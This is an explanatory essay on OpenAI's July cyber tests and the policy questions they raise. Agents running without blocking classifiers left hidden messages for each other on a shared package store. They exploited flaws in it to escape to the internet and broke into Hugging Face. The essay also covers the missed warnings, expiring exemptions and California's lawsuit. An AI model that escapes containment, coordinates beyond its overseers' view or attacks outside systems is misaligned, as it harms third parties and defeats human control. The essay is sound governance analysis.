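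Limiting the change to the 40 verified accounts avoids most of the danger. If the filter receives 100 dangerous requests a day, lowering its catch rate from 95% to 85% for everyone would let through two or three more of them in six hours. Lowering it for only those accounts would probably let through no additional ones.

### What OpenAI switched off for the July tests

OpenAI's tests in July used ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, and without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

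The test required the blocking classifiers to be off, but it didn't require less monitoring, because software that only watches a model and alerts staff doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its production system prompt, together with the software around the model, could make attacks on infrastructure during this test more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI made these estimates when it already knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. It gives no figures on whether the prompt also lowered the models' scores on the intended tasks, which anyone approving the test would have wanted to know.

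With the classifiers off, OpenAI relied on containment. Each agent worked in its own isolated container without direct access to the internet. Agents installed software from Artifactory, an internal package store, and many jobs shared one login to it. Agents discovered they could leave each other messages there, and then exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

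Several other features of the test made an escape more likely. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and METR cites an estimate by its designers that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its products allow. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

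As with the GPT-4o update, an approver who reviewed each of these features separately might have found nothing wrong. The danger came from combining a persistent model with impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service with a way out. An approver who considered the whole test could have asked OpenAI to remove the unsolved tasks, though this would also have removed any that were solvable but very hard.

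### When people noticed

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. By 26 May, agents in training had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the flaws it knew about. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

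Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. Other employees had already seen the messages, but this key evidence hadn't reached those leaders when the tests resumed.

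### Whether anyone had to approve the tests

OpenAI doesn't say who, if anyone, had to approve testing these models without classifiers in that environment, or who decided to resume the tests on 7 July. METR couldn't settle the matter because it had agreed with OpenAI to limit its investigation to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs. Neither investigation shows whether somebody approved the combination and misjudged it, or whether no approval was required.

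OpenAI's published rules don't clearly fill the gap. OpenAI explains that the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold. The risk process in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released externally and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. The research model in the July tests was never meant for release.

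OpenAI now plans to clarify who can pause a test, isolate systems and approve their return to use after a model misbehaves. This suggests that those rights weren't clear enough in July. The plan covers decisions made after something has gone wrong, but not the earlier decision to switch the classifiers off.

### Exemptions that expire

Tests without classifiers will remain necessary, so a developer needs a way to approve them without treating each one as a crisis. It could require a written exemption that records:

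- which safeguards staff will switch off, and why the test needs each one off
- the model, the tasks, the number of agents and how long they can work
- the containment that replaces the missing safeguards, with evidence that it holds against this particular model
- who can stop the test
- the date on which the exemption ends, and the events that would end it sooner

Suppose OpenAI had approved the cyber tests for two weeks from 22 June, on condition that the exemption would end if an agent reached the internet or contacted another agent without permission. The discovery on 27 June would have ended the exemption. The staff on call wouldn't have had to decide whether to stop the tests, because continuing them would have required a new approval.

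The approver would then have had to decide on 7 July whether the rebuilt system was safe. The repairs could easily have looked convincing, since OpenAI had blocked every flaw it knew about. But the approver could have limited approval to a short trial with a few agents, while people watched their network traffic. The agents reached the internet within about a day of the restart, so such a trial would have had a good chance of exposing the problem. Under the change screen, a test without an approved plan would also have needed the agreement of an outside assessor and a regulator.

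Software can enforce an exemption's end date if staff need a digital key to run a model without its classifiers and the key expires with the exemption. A key that expires halfway through a test will annoy researchers, who may then ask for long exemptions with vague conditions. A developer could allow longer exemptions for weaker models and keep short ones for models that might be able to escape the test environment.

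Training is harder to handle this way because it can last much longer than a test and the model changes during training. When OpenAI later examined a training run behind the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task, and that the training had sometimes rewarded this. An approver who saw only the model's behaviour at the start of the run would have missed the increase. A training exemption should therefore expire at set points in the run, and each renewal should depend on what monitoring has found since the last approval.

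### What OpenAI has adopted since

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in July and blocked ExploitGym from running. It now requires stronger isolation for risky model code, with two separate layers of network controls. It also didn't let other cyber tests, even lower-risk ones, restart automatically. Each type of work must first meet its own conditions on networks, prompts, monitoring and review. This is a much better restart rule than the one OpenAI appears to have followed on 7 July, when fixing the known flaws was enough.

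It has since added checks before work begins, including a required safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using safety cases for development decisions, including training and fine-tuning, as well as for releases.

A safety case is useful for a test because staff have to write down what they are relying on. For the July tests, it would have needed a claim such as "an agent that misuses Artifactory still can't reach the internet". The escape on 26 May had already disproved that claim, as anyone comparing the document with the incident log could have seen. But a safety case helps much less if the team that wants to run the test also approves it.

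OpenAI's September proposal would extend a simpler form of this documentation to frontier training. For its own runs, OpenAI is also setting thresholds that determine whether misbehaviour requires immediate containment, correction during training, or correction before the next run. These thresholds could also be used to end a training exemption early.

OpenAI's newer safety reviews take place before internal use and before external release. They might not have covered the model that attacked Hugging Face, because only a few researchers used it and OpenAI never intended to release it. The safety cases for individual research jobs are therefore more likely than these reviews to prevent a similar accident.

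OpenAI's November account says only that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a research team might remove a model's classifiers without the group considering the decision. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the group's review before staff run a model with advanced cyber skills without its usual safeguards. Routine tests under an approved plan could go ahead without a new review.

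Other developers have had similar accidents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other AI companies have disclosed a series of escapes by agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness even when it was unsure how important they were. Earlier disclosure would help other developers see which kinds of containment have failed before they approve their own tests.

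### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections when it trains and experiments with models. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about the security of its tests, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state argues that this conduct violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these claims.

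Removing classifiers for a test doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a developer has to learn what its models can do. The allegation that OpenAI carried on despite signs of escape is stronger, and the company's timeline supports part of it. The timeline fits less well with the state's allegation that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and the two companies compared their evidence.

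OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, denies obstructing the investigation, and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to Detrow and Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). The company says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to a June case in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI also cites the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

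The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing and development safe. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but an order about future tests would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

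The wording of such an order would determine whether the court or the state had a say over future settings. If a judge told OpenAI only to test its models safely, OpenAI would still choose every setting, and the court would get involved only when the state alleged a breach. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to keep monitoring on whenever its classifiers are off. OpenAI would then need the court's approval to relax that rule. The order could also require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before each test, so that the state had time to object.

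A group of state attorneys general has asked for something closer to prior approval. They demanded in a letter, described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter can't compel OpenAI to stop, but a court order on the same terms could. Someone would then have to assess OpenAI's evidence, and a judge would probably need an expert to do it.

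The suit could also reveal who approved the July tests. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could still include binding rules on tests, like the commitments OpenAI made to California about its board committee in 2025, but the public might learn less about how the company made its decisions.

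A court order would be a clumsy way to control settings that change every week, and a very strict one could make people less safe. If OpenAI risked a penalty each time it tested a model without classifiers, it might run fewer of these tests and release models whose abilities it understood poorly. An order that required monitoring, independent layers of containment and an end date for each exemption would make this much less likely, because OpenAI could still measure what its models can do.
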